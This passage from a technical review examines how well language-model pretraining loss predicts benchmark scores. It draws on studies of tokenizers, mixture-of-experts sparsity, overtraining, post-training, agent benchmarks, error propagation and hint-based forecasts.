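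The evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues also concerns task loss rather than accuracy. One Mamba model followed the power law closely on ARC-Challenge without ever scoring above chance. Models with equal task loss can still get different scores, which may be why the tokenizer results seem to conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only a few tokenizers over a wide range of losses, which makes a small shift hard to see. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared the scores of 85 models of similar ability, so small shifts could change the ranking.

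Later training can also make models with similar pretraining loss score differently, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports for some models after fine-tuning. But the main obstacle to comparing developers' losses is that their training data are almost never the same.

### Which developers publish losses

Several developers still publish losses, but usually measured on their own text. *Neurograf v1* (2026), about a family of Romanian models, reports that validation loss fell from 0.8867 bits per byte with 160 million parameters to 0.5876 with 6 billion. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), about a Tamil model, reports a final validation loss of 1.903 per token. Even if the second paper's loss were converted to bits per byte, nobody could tell from these numbers which model was better, because one predicts Romanian and the other Tamil.

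Poolside does much the same on a larger scale in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which includes curves of loss against training tokens for models with 2 to 16 billion parameters, all trained on the company's own data mixture. Such figures are useful for comparing models from the same developer, but outsiders can't use them to compare models from different developers.

Open projects are more helpful. Marin, the community behind the Delphi models, publishes training logs that include loss on the English part of C4. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) uses these losses along with smoothed training losses from StepLaw, another open collection of runs. It first removes unfinished, unstable and failed runs, including any whose final loss was more than 0.3 above the best for the same model size and amount of data. However, *Reading the Tea Leaves,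 Again* (2026) warns that the figure Marin logs as training loss may not be pure cross-entropy. Developers sometimes add penalties to the quantity that training minimizes, and these don't measure how well the model predicts text.

The leading closed models are missing from this list, and their developers disclose little that would help to interpret a loss. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute, among other topics. Meta described its Llama 3 forecast in detail but released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford (2025). Even if such a company published a model's loss, forecasters could not tell whether its training data were similar enough for the equal-loss rule to apply.

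### What an outside forecaster can do

Anyone can download an open model and measure its loss on text of their choice. This takes little compute because the model only has to read the text once. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes one ready-made option, the public validation set used for Olmo 3. It has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and code. Some of this text may be in other models' training data, so adding documents that appeared after all the models finished training would help.

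*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) points out that losses per byte are comparable only if the text preparation and scoring rules are the same. For example, if one evaluation program gives the model a page of context before scoring begins and another starts scoring from the first word, the first will report a lower loss for the same model.

The sample must also be large enough to keep sampling error small. In *One Byte, One Token*, the original model's English score came from 96 passages of 4,096 bytes each and had a standard error of 0.017 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, this is 0.047 nats per token, or 2.8 points of accuracy on a curve that rises by 60 points per nat. Much of this error cancels when two models read the same passages, but not when a forecaster compares a new measurement with a published number for different text.

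Open models' losses can be measured on a common validation set, but the relationship between loss and benchmark score still differs between developers because their models learned from different data. The forecaster can fit a separate curve for each developer's models, if there are enough of them, or use task loss, whose relationship to accuracy seems to depend less on the training data. The forecaster can also fit one curve to all the models and treat the scatter between developers as part of the forecast's uncertainty.

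None of this works for a closed model, because measuring its loss requires the probability it gives to every token in a text, and outsiders can't run the model themselves to get those probabilities. A forecaster could estimate the model's size and training data and put them into the Hoffmann formula. But the formula would give the loss of a hypothetical model with the 2022 tokenizer, training data and validation text, so that loss shouldn't be used with a curve fitted to losses on C4. Outsiders therefore have to forecast a closed model's benchmark scores directly from compute or from earlier scores, and for most of these models the compute is itself an estimate.

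## When models with equal loss differ in ability

Under the equal-loss rule, two models that learned from the same data and have the same loss on the same text should have about the same ability. Most of the evidence for this rule comes from testing base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, on knowledge and common sense. The rule can fail when developers change the optimizer or the architecture. It also doesn't cover post-trained models, which account for most of the scores that companies now publish.

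### Same predictions, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, separated ability from loss by using artificial sentences generated from random grammars and other known processes, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in a missing word until the loss was close to this minimum, where all the models make nearly the same predictions. To compare the models, they trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to recover a hidden grammatical category. The table shows the results for one kind of text, whose lowest possible loss was 3.196. The first two models have 235 million parameters.

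| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an extra objective designed to harm later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model that represents a sentence only by the correct probabilities for the missing word. It has perfect loss but the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the text. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

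They attribute these differences to flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. Under idealized conditions, they prove that ordinary training drifts towards flatter regions even after the loss reaches its minimum, because the random choice of training examples keeps moving the parameters. On a third task, the model with the harmful objective was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one and 5.5 points less accurate.

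A multiple-choice test scored from the models' probabilities would not reveal such differences, since models with identical probabilities pick identical answers. The differences appear only when someone trains the model further or builds a classifier on top of it. Real language models are also harder to train to their minimum loss, so two with the same average loss can still predict particular tokens differently.

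### Sparse models

Many leading models now use a design called mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to k of E subnetworks, known as experts. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the computation per token. A model's sparsity is the share of experts that each token doesn't use, 1 − k/E.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 experts active per token. When they added experts and kept everything else fixed, training and validation loss fell steadily, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose as expected. Accuracy on GSM8K, however, rose to a peak and then declined while the loss was still falling. In a second set of models, trained mainly on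 code, scores on two programming benchmarks also peaked and then declined once the models used enough computation per token.

Earlier results seemed to show that the equal-loss rule held across architectures, but they came from tests much like the two on which scores still tracked loss here. The rule failed on mathematics and code.

The loss on GSM8K's correct answers also began to rise, so task loss gives a warning that general loss does not. A forecaster could still miss it, because the Hoffmann formula, which many forecasters fit to task loss, can only fall as models grow. It would extrapolate the early improvement past the point where the loss starts to rise.

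Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes, both as intuitions. The first is a shortage of data per expert. If the router spreads tokens evenly and sends each one to 2 experts, each of 8 experts processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, while each of 256 experts processes only about 1 billion. The extra parameters can store more facts, which helps with trivia, but each expert has less material to learn a procedure from. Mathematics scores were best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, including idle parameters. The second cause is computation per token. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

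At equal training loss, models trained with lower learning rates scored better on mathematics, even though higher learning rates produced flatter models by the researchers' measure. Flatness therefore does not fully explain the differences in ability. It may matter more for how well a model withstands further training than for what the model can do beforehand.

The turning point probably depends on the training budget. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more data, sparser models would become better at reasoning too. They trained one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, which raised its TriviaQA score from 27.9% to 53.5% but its GSM8K score only from 31.8% to 36.3%. Most of the additional text came from the general web, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a different data mixture.

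*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports a similar result in a much larger sparse model. Using 2.5 times as many attention heads did not improve training loss but consistently raised scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The paper mentions this briefly while describing a design choice, so it adds only a little to the evidence from the controlled experiments.

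### Long training can make models fragile

More training text lowers a model's loss, but it can make the model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized data set. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint at following instructions, the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

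If fine-tuning changes the parameters by Δ, a standard approximation for the resulting rise in general loss is

rise in loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

‖Δ‖ is the size of the change, and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, which is high in a sharp region. As pretraining continues, the loss falls more slowly and κ increases. Eventually the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds the gain from pretraining, so further pretraining raises the loss after fine-tuning.

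The OLMo comparison alone could not establish this, because the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. The longer they pretrained a model, the more its loss rose when they added a fixed amount of random noise to the parameters or fine-tuned it at a fixed learning rate. With more noise or a higher fine-tuning learning rate, the turning point came earlier in pretraining.

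No such reversal appeared in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have reached their turning point. A forecaster can't tell from these results where the turning point is for a leading model.

Springer and colleagues compared models with different losses, but Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also compared models at equal loss. They used an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss landscape. At each step, it moves the parameters a short way in a direction that raises the loss, then calculates the update from there. Among checkpoints with 60 million parameters and the same pretraining loss, those trained this way consistently forgot less during fine-tuning than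 those trained with a standard optimizer.

The researchers then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion tokens with one optimizer or the other. The two versions had nearly equal average benchmark scores, 42.9 with the flat-seeking optimizer and 43.2 with the standard one. After fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems, the flat-seeking version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the standard version did. It also lost less after fine-tuning on two other data sets, but the flat-seeking optimizer gave no benefit with a fourth, which contained text about music.

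van Adrichem and colleagues cite all three of these studies for the claim that lower loss does not reliably mean better task performance. The claim is right for models that undergo further training. For base models, the studies offer little support, since Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining improved the base model on every benchmark they tried. The sparse models are better evidence that a base model's score can fall while its loss improves.

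### Predicting scores after post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The model then attempts problems itself in reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Whether pretraining loss predicts the final score depends heavily on what else differs between the models.

In an unfavorable case, loss predicted the better of two models less often than random guessing would. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each one. The variant with the lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs on common-sense tests, 38% on questions with supporting documents and 35% on questions answered from memory.

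Results this far below 50% suggest a systematic bias rather than a lack of information. Choosing the variant with the *higher* perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of pairs. Some variants were trained to fill in gaps in a text instead of, or as well as, predicting the next token. Perplexity on next-token prediction favors models trained for that task, while the gap-filling objective may have helped with the later tasks. The study is a reason not to compare models by perplexity when their training objectives differ, though few forecasters would do so.

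Loss is a much better guide to ability when the training recipe stays the same. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic lines of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles a model solved on its first attempt when the models compared had the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute.

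They describe the early part of reinforcement learning with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

score = R + B · log₁₀(C / C₀)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. B was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. Two models with the same pretraining loss can score differently if one had more reinforcement learning. The gap between a strong and a weak base model can also widen as both receive more reinforcement learning, although their scores must eventually level off.

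A billion-parameter language model gave similar results in mathematics. Between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, later checkpoints scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which also studied early checkpoints, found that base models that could solve more problems within k attempts generally also solved more within k attempts after reinforcement learning.

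In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. Springer, Watts and their colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so models changed mainly by that method may be damaged less than the ones they tested.

But post-training does not necessarily repair a weakness from pretraining. Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their sparse models and, separately, took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at each question. Both methods raised GSM8K scores, but accuracy still peaked and then declined as the loss fell. When they removed GSM8K-style problems from the pretraining data, the base models showed the same pattern, but it changed somewhat after reinforcement learning.

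### Agents, tools and test setups

Leading models now often work as agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a command line. This makes the base model's score almost useless for forecasting. On SWE-bench Verified, base models solve almost no tasks even with many attempts, because they can't reliably write a valid tool command.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on ten open base models that would predict how the models' post-trained versions rank on this benchmark. They recorded successful runs by stronger agents on a different benchmark and measured each base model's loss on the agents' actions. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

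| Measurement on the base model | Rank correlation with the post-trained score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | −0.394 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.091 |
| RepoBench (completing code within a larger project) | 0.830 |
| Loss on all steps of successful agent runs | 0.915 |
| Loss only on the step that first solved the task | 0.964 |

These correlations are uncertain because they come from only ten models. The approximate 95% interval is −0.82 to 0.31 for HumanEval and 0.85 to 0.99 for the last row. The negative value for HumanEval could be chance, but the gap between it and the agent-based losses is too large to dismiss. The task losses that correlated well were measured on text very similar to what the finished agent must write, so they do not show that average loss on web pages would correlate as well.

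A correct ranking of models also doesn't determine their actual scores. To hold post-training constant, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models with the same recipe and tested them with the same program. The table compares the results with the published scores of the developers' own post-trained versions.

| Base model | Loss on the solving step (bits per byte) | Score with the shared recipe | Published score | Difference (points) |
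|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% | 7.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% | 8.0 |

Each row describes one base model with one pretraining loss, so the differences of 7 to 10 points must come from post-training and the test setup. In a two-stage forecast, they count as translation error. Much of this error is common to all three models, so adding 8.6 points to each score from the shared recipe would bring it within 2 points of the published score. This calculation estimates and tests the shift on the same three models, so the adjusted score for a new developer's model could easily be off by more.

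Changing only the test setup, such as the answer format or the time allowed for reasoning, can also change a score a lot. In tests of the sparse models, adding worked examples to the prompt made GSM8K scores unstable and much lower for models with few experts. A loss-to-accuracy curve is therefore valid only for a particular prompt, reasoning budget and set of tools.

A developer can account for these differences by giving every model in the ladder the planned model's post-training and test setup, as far as small models can use them. Outsiders usually know neither the post-training recipe nor the amount of reinforcement learning. They can use earlier models to estimate the typical shift in scores, but a new training method or better tools can change that shift without changing pretraining loss.

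### Does loss still order models within one family?

Supporters of loss-based forecasts can reply that most of these failures come from comparing models that were built differently. If one developer trains a series of models with the same architecture, data and post-training, lower loss should still mean a better model.

The chess experiments are the best evidence for this, because they cover a 200-fold range of model sizes and hold the recipe fixed. At each model size, checkpoints with more pretraining still performed better after supervised fine-tuning. But chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and train on one kind of data, so their loss measures something much closer to the final task than loss on web text does. The mathematics experiment is more realistic but uses only one model size. The shared-recipe test on coding agents put the three models in the expected order, but a random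 ordering would do so one time in six.

There are also exceptions within a single family of models. Nakamura and colleagues kept the data and the basic design fixed and changed only the number of experts, yet the model with the lowest loss was not the best at mathematics. In the OLMo-1B series, even the architecture stayed the same, but of the checkpoints at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, the one with the lower loss did worse after instruction tuning.

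## How much error each step adds

Exceptions like these show that translating loss into a score can fail, but not how much more or less error it usually adds than forecasting the loss does.

### How the errors combine

As before, L is the true loss, L̂ the forecast loss, g the fitted curve, μ the model's average score over equivalent checkpoints and e the random deviation of the one tested. If the loss error is small, the error in predicted accuracy is approximately

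g(L̂) − (μ + e) ≈ −m · (L̂ − L) + [g(L) − μ] − e

The first term comes from the loss forecast, the second from the curve and the third from noise in the score. The slope m is the gain in accuracy per unit of loss removed. For an S-curve with height a and steepness k,

m = a · k · u · (1 − u)

where u is the model's position on the curve, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

On a curve that rises by 75 points with a steepness of 8, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5 points per 0.01 of loss, so a loss error of 0.02 shifts the predicted score by 3 points. When the model is 2% of the way up the curve, or 2% short of the top, the same error shifts the score by about 0.2 points.

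If the three errors are independent, their variances add. For example, if their standard deviations are 3 points for the loss forecast, 3.5 for the curve and 0.5 for noise, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 3.5² + 0.5²), or 4.6 points. A perfect loss forecast would reduce it only to 3.5 points, and a perfect curve only to 3.0. The errors can also be related, as they were on the two ARC benchmarks in the Allen Institute's ladder study.

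Slopes also differ between benchmarks. The table uses the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted in that study, with loss in bits per byte.

| Benchmark | Height of the curve (points) | Steepness | Cost of a 0.02 loss error at the midpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73 | 12.74 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78 | 5.91 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 74 | 4.83 | 1.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 2.21 | 1.0 |

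The same error in predicted task loss changes the forecast score almost five times as much on HellaSwag as on CommonsenseQA. This is why the forecast of the 7B model's CommonsenseQA score was off by only 3.1 points, even though the predicted task loss was 11.7% too low.

A measure that predicts accuracy better can still produce a worse forecast. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss based on the relative probability of the correct answer, which takes the wrong options into account. When given the true value of this loss, their curves missed the two target models' accuracies by 2.75% on average, compared with 3.6% for ordinary task loss. But the complete forecasts were worse, with average errors of 5.1 and 5.3 points, up from 3.8 and 4.2 with ordinary task loss.

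The new loss covers a narrow range, so the curve from loss to accuracy is very steep. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model with 83% accuracy has a loss of 0.65. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in the predicted loss led to a 2.9% error in accuracy, although the curve itself was off by only 0.9%.

### The error that remains when the loss is known

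Giving the S-curves the true loss isolates the error from the second step. Hu and colleagues did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* and found an average error of 3.56 points.

That average mostly reflects MMLU, whose subjects count as 57 of the 66 tasks. With the same weighting, always guessing a task's average accuracy in the fitting data would miss by about 4.1 points, so knowing the exact loss removed only about an eighth of the error. It helped more on the nine other benchmarks, where the average error fell from 5.7 points to 3.6.

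Comparing the curves with a better predictor can show how much of the remaining error was avoidable. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 144 published training runs. It forecasts accuracy for the last 80% of a new run from the accuracies measured during the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text at the 20% point. It uses no later losses, and its average error was 1.99 points.

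| Benchmark | S-curve with true loss (points) | Network with early accuracies only (points) | Network with token probabilities too (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Winogrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the S-curve with a network that used the run's early accuracies. The other 10% came from adding the token probabilities. Adding the average loss instead gave no benefit.

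On HellaSwag, almost all of the S-curve's error was avoidable, so scores must have followed a regular path within each run, but one curve did not fit every run. On BoolQ, most of the error remained with every method, which suggests noise. The shape of the curve seems to matter less. A more flexible formula, which lets the trend change partway and was also given the true loss, missed by an average of 3.5 points across the ten benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve.

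The network's result shows that the S-curves' error is not all noise. But a forecaster planning a training run can't use the network to remove that error, because a fifth of the run must be completed first. The method is useful for decisions once a run is under way. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

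Among other developers' models, the S-curves did worst on the Pythia family and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. These models differed from the fitted models in training data, size and architecture, so the test cannot show which difference mattered most.

Using a model's own checkpoints avoids this problem. Bhagia and colleagues could not use their small models to forecast accuracy on MMLU when models answer by letter, so they fitted an S-curve to checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's training. Given the true final loss, this curve predicted the final accuracy with a relative error of 3.0%. For the 13B model, they needed only the first quarter of training, and the error was 1.0%. Loss can predict accuracy quite closely when the curve comes from the same run, but by then the developer has already done much of the training.

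### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

A direct forecast has no separate translation step. Krajewski and colleagues tested this approach at Apple with 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Their main formula leaves out the constant for a score ceiling:

−ln Q = A / C^α

As before, C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if α is 0.2, a tenfold increase in compute raises Q from 50% to about 65%, and a second tenfold increase raises it to about 76%.

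The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, all at 20 tokens per parameter, and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the results with those from another direct formula, which has six constants, and from two kinds of two-stage forecast based on task loss.

| Method | Average relative error | Average error (points) |
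|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Direct, six constants | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, S-curve | 6.4% | 4.7 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 |

Krajewski and colleagues describe these as averages over all their benchmarks, but the direct methods' averages match their separate results only if taken over five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and the science test SciQ. The two-stage averages presumably cover the same five. Over all twelve benchmarks, the two-constant formula had an average relative error of 4.7%, or 2.0 points. On LBPP, a difficult programming test, it missed by 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was a relative error of 13.4%.

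They attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to compounding, in which the second step amplifies errors from the first. That is plausible, but they don't report how accurate the second step was when given the true loss, so the comparison can't show which step was responsible. The two-stage fits were also less accurate on the smaller models used for fitting, with a typical error of 1.7 points for the S-curve version and 1.1 for the two-constant formula, so some of the disadvantage was present before any extrapolation.

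The ladder study seems to contradict this result, but its direct fits failed on some benchmarks. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, their average error across eight benchmarks exceeded 30 points. The direct method did worse than the two-stage method on only four of the eight, so its errors on those four must have averaged more than 50 points, which is too large for a working fit. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted formula gave the same accuracy for every model size.

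The two studies gave the direct method very different tasks.

| | Apple study | Ladder study |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 130 | 16 in the ladder |
| Constants in the direct formula | 2 | 7 |
| Compute of the largest target, relative to the largest model in the fit | 6.7 times | about 200 times |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | up to 200 in the ladder, 380 and 570 in the targets |

The difference in tokens per parameter is probably not the main cause. Krajewski and colleagues also tested a direct formula with four constants and separate terms for model size and data. Its predictions missed by 1.8 points on average on held-out runs, including those with 160 tokens per parameter, a ratio not used to fit the formula.

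The amount of data per constant is a better explanation. The direct formula had to fit all seven of its constants to the ladder's 16 finished models. The two-stage method had nine constants, but it could fit the four in its S-curve to about 1,400 checkpoints. Unfinished models provide data on how loss relates to accuracy, though not on what loss a finished model will reach. The extra step therefore helps a forecaster with few finished runs but may reduce accuracy for one with many.

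Both methods tend to be less accurate when they extrapolate further. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the compute used for their two-stage fit from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The Apple result doesn't show that direct forecasts would stay accurate that far out. In the experiments with hints on the Delphi models, an ordinary direct curve extended by a factor of 1,000 predicted a GSM8K score 13 points too low.

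OpenAI had already used a direct forecast for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to smaller models trained with 1,000 times less compute and predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval. The trend was smooth on average, although pass rates on some problems fell as models grew.

To calculate the usual score from the average logarithm, as from the average loss on a set of answers, a forecaster also needs to know how success is spread across the problems. This kind of direct forecast can therefore still need a final conversion to the usual score.

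### When the loss forecast fails

The first step is accurate only if the small models are well trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of hyperparameters at each model size. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% with 4 million parameters and 28.1% with 134 million.

A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. At four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is 0.28 nats per token, about 15 times the average error of the Delphi team's loss forecasts.

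Poor tuning can also bias the forecast. If the smallest models are furthest from their best loss, improvement with scale looks faster than it is, and the predicted loss for a large model is too low. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through two models, the second with ten times the compute of the first, and extends it to 100 times the compute of the second. If the smaller model's loss is 0.05 nats too high, the forecast will be 0.10 nats too low.

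Under the theory that Lourie and colleagues use, the expected gap from the best loss shrinks with the number of random trials M as

gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in the settings that noticeably affect the loss. Doubling the number of trials reduces the gap by 29% if γ is 4 and by 75% if γ is 1. Estimates of γ fell towards 1 as models grew, which helps explain why large models are easier to tune.

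Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of model size and data reduced it by 50%. How the researchers counted parameters made little difference. Tuning very small models thoroughly is feasible, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

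Tuning does not remove the uncertainty about irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that place the normalization layers differently. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, they predicted that the one that was worse at the tested sizes would eventually overtake the other. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, they predicted that it never would. They could not tell from the small models which assumption was right.

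Long extrapolations can also be inaccurate with an ordinary training recipe. In the ladder study, forecasts of general loss on C4 were 2.0% too low for the 7B model and 3.8% too low for the 13B model. These errors are 10 and 19 times the Delphi team's 0.2% error.

### Which step is weaker

The curve's slope allows a comparison between these errors and the S-curves' average error of 3.56 points. Gadre and colleagues' formula for the average of 17 tasks gives a slope of about 24 points per nat at a loss of 2.5 nats. Single benchmarks can have steeper curves, so the table also uses the 60 points per nat from the earlier example.

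| Difference or error in loss | Size (nats) | Effect at 24 points per nat | Effect at 60 points per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between random seeds | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delphi team's forecasts | 0.018 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2022 and 2024 Hoffmann constants, 1 trillion parameters | 0.083 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain Hoffmann fit to the Delphi models | 0.149 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

When loss forecasts are as good as the Delphi team's, the average error from translating loss into benchmark scores is about three to eight times the error caused by the loss forecast. When the loss forecast comes from a plain fit to the same models, it adds at least as much error as the translation. This comparison is rough because the losses, slopes and translation errors come from different models and texts, but the gap between a good and a poor loss forecast is large enough to change which step adds more error.

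In the ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues replaced the predicted task losses with the true ones, and the average relative error in predicted accuracy fell from 5.9% to 3.7% for the 7B model and from 6.1% to 3.5% for the 13B model. About three fifths of the error remained when the loss was known. Translating loss into accuracy was the larger source of error on average, but the loss forecast was also poor, and it caused most of the error on CommonsenseQA.

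Converting loss into a benchmark score is most likely to add more error than forecasting the loss when the curve relating loss to score comes from other developers' models, or when post-training changes the score without changing the pretraining loss. The conversion also adds most of the error near chance level and near the ceiling, where the curve is flat. The loss forecast is more likely to add the larger error when all the models share the same data, the target model is on a steep part of the curve, and the small models are badly tuned or much smaller than the target.

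A developer can estimate how much error each step adds before training the target model by leaving the largest of the small models out of both fits. The developer then predicts that model's score twice, once from its forecast loss and once from its true loss, and compares both predictions with the actual score to separate the errors of the two steps. The real forecast extrapolates further than this test, so both errors may grow, possibly at different rates.

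## Predictors that use more than average loss

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in their loss on the few tokens that decide an answer. Two small models can also both score zero on a benchmark although one is much closer to succeeding. Several research groups have tried to capture these differences. Some make the benchmark easier until small models score above zero. Others measure how well a model predicts worked solutions, predict performance on each question separately, or start from scores on other benchmarks.

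### Giving small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues add hints to a benchmark and control their strength with a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. Their three methods of producing hints include truncation and masking. Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, so at H = 0.4 the model sees the first 40%. Masking hides a random share of the solution's words, 60% at H = 0.4. In both cases, they remove the final answer so that the model can't copy it.

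Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts these into probabilities. The program adds the logits of the two models:

combined logit = logit of the tested model + H · logit of the teacher

The teacher has the full solution in its prompt, so a higher H pulls the tested model towards a correct answer.

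Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, even for models that score almost nothing without hints. On GSM8K, Delphi models stay at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOPs. With half of the solution's words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%. The researchers fit one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A and B are the top and bottom of the curve, and accuracy stays at the floor F until the curve rises above it. β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly compute and hints raise accuracy, so their ratio shows how much compute has the same effect as a given level of hints. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 6, raising H by 0.25 would help as much as ten times the compute. A model with 10²⁰ FLOPs and H = 0.75 would score the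 same as a model with 10²³ FLOPs and no hints. The small model's scores with hints therefore show a part of the curve that only much larger models reach without them. To make a forecast, the researchers set H to 0 and enter the planned compute.

The GSM8K forecast described earlier for the largest Delphi model used logit mixing. It came within 3 points of the actual score, while an ordinary curve's forecast was 13 points too low. The ordinary curve was still 12 points too low after the researchers added models with up to a tenth of the target's compute. They repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest was 6.6, in a forecast from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

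These results depended on training three models with different random seeds at each smaller budget and averaging their scores. With one seed per budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

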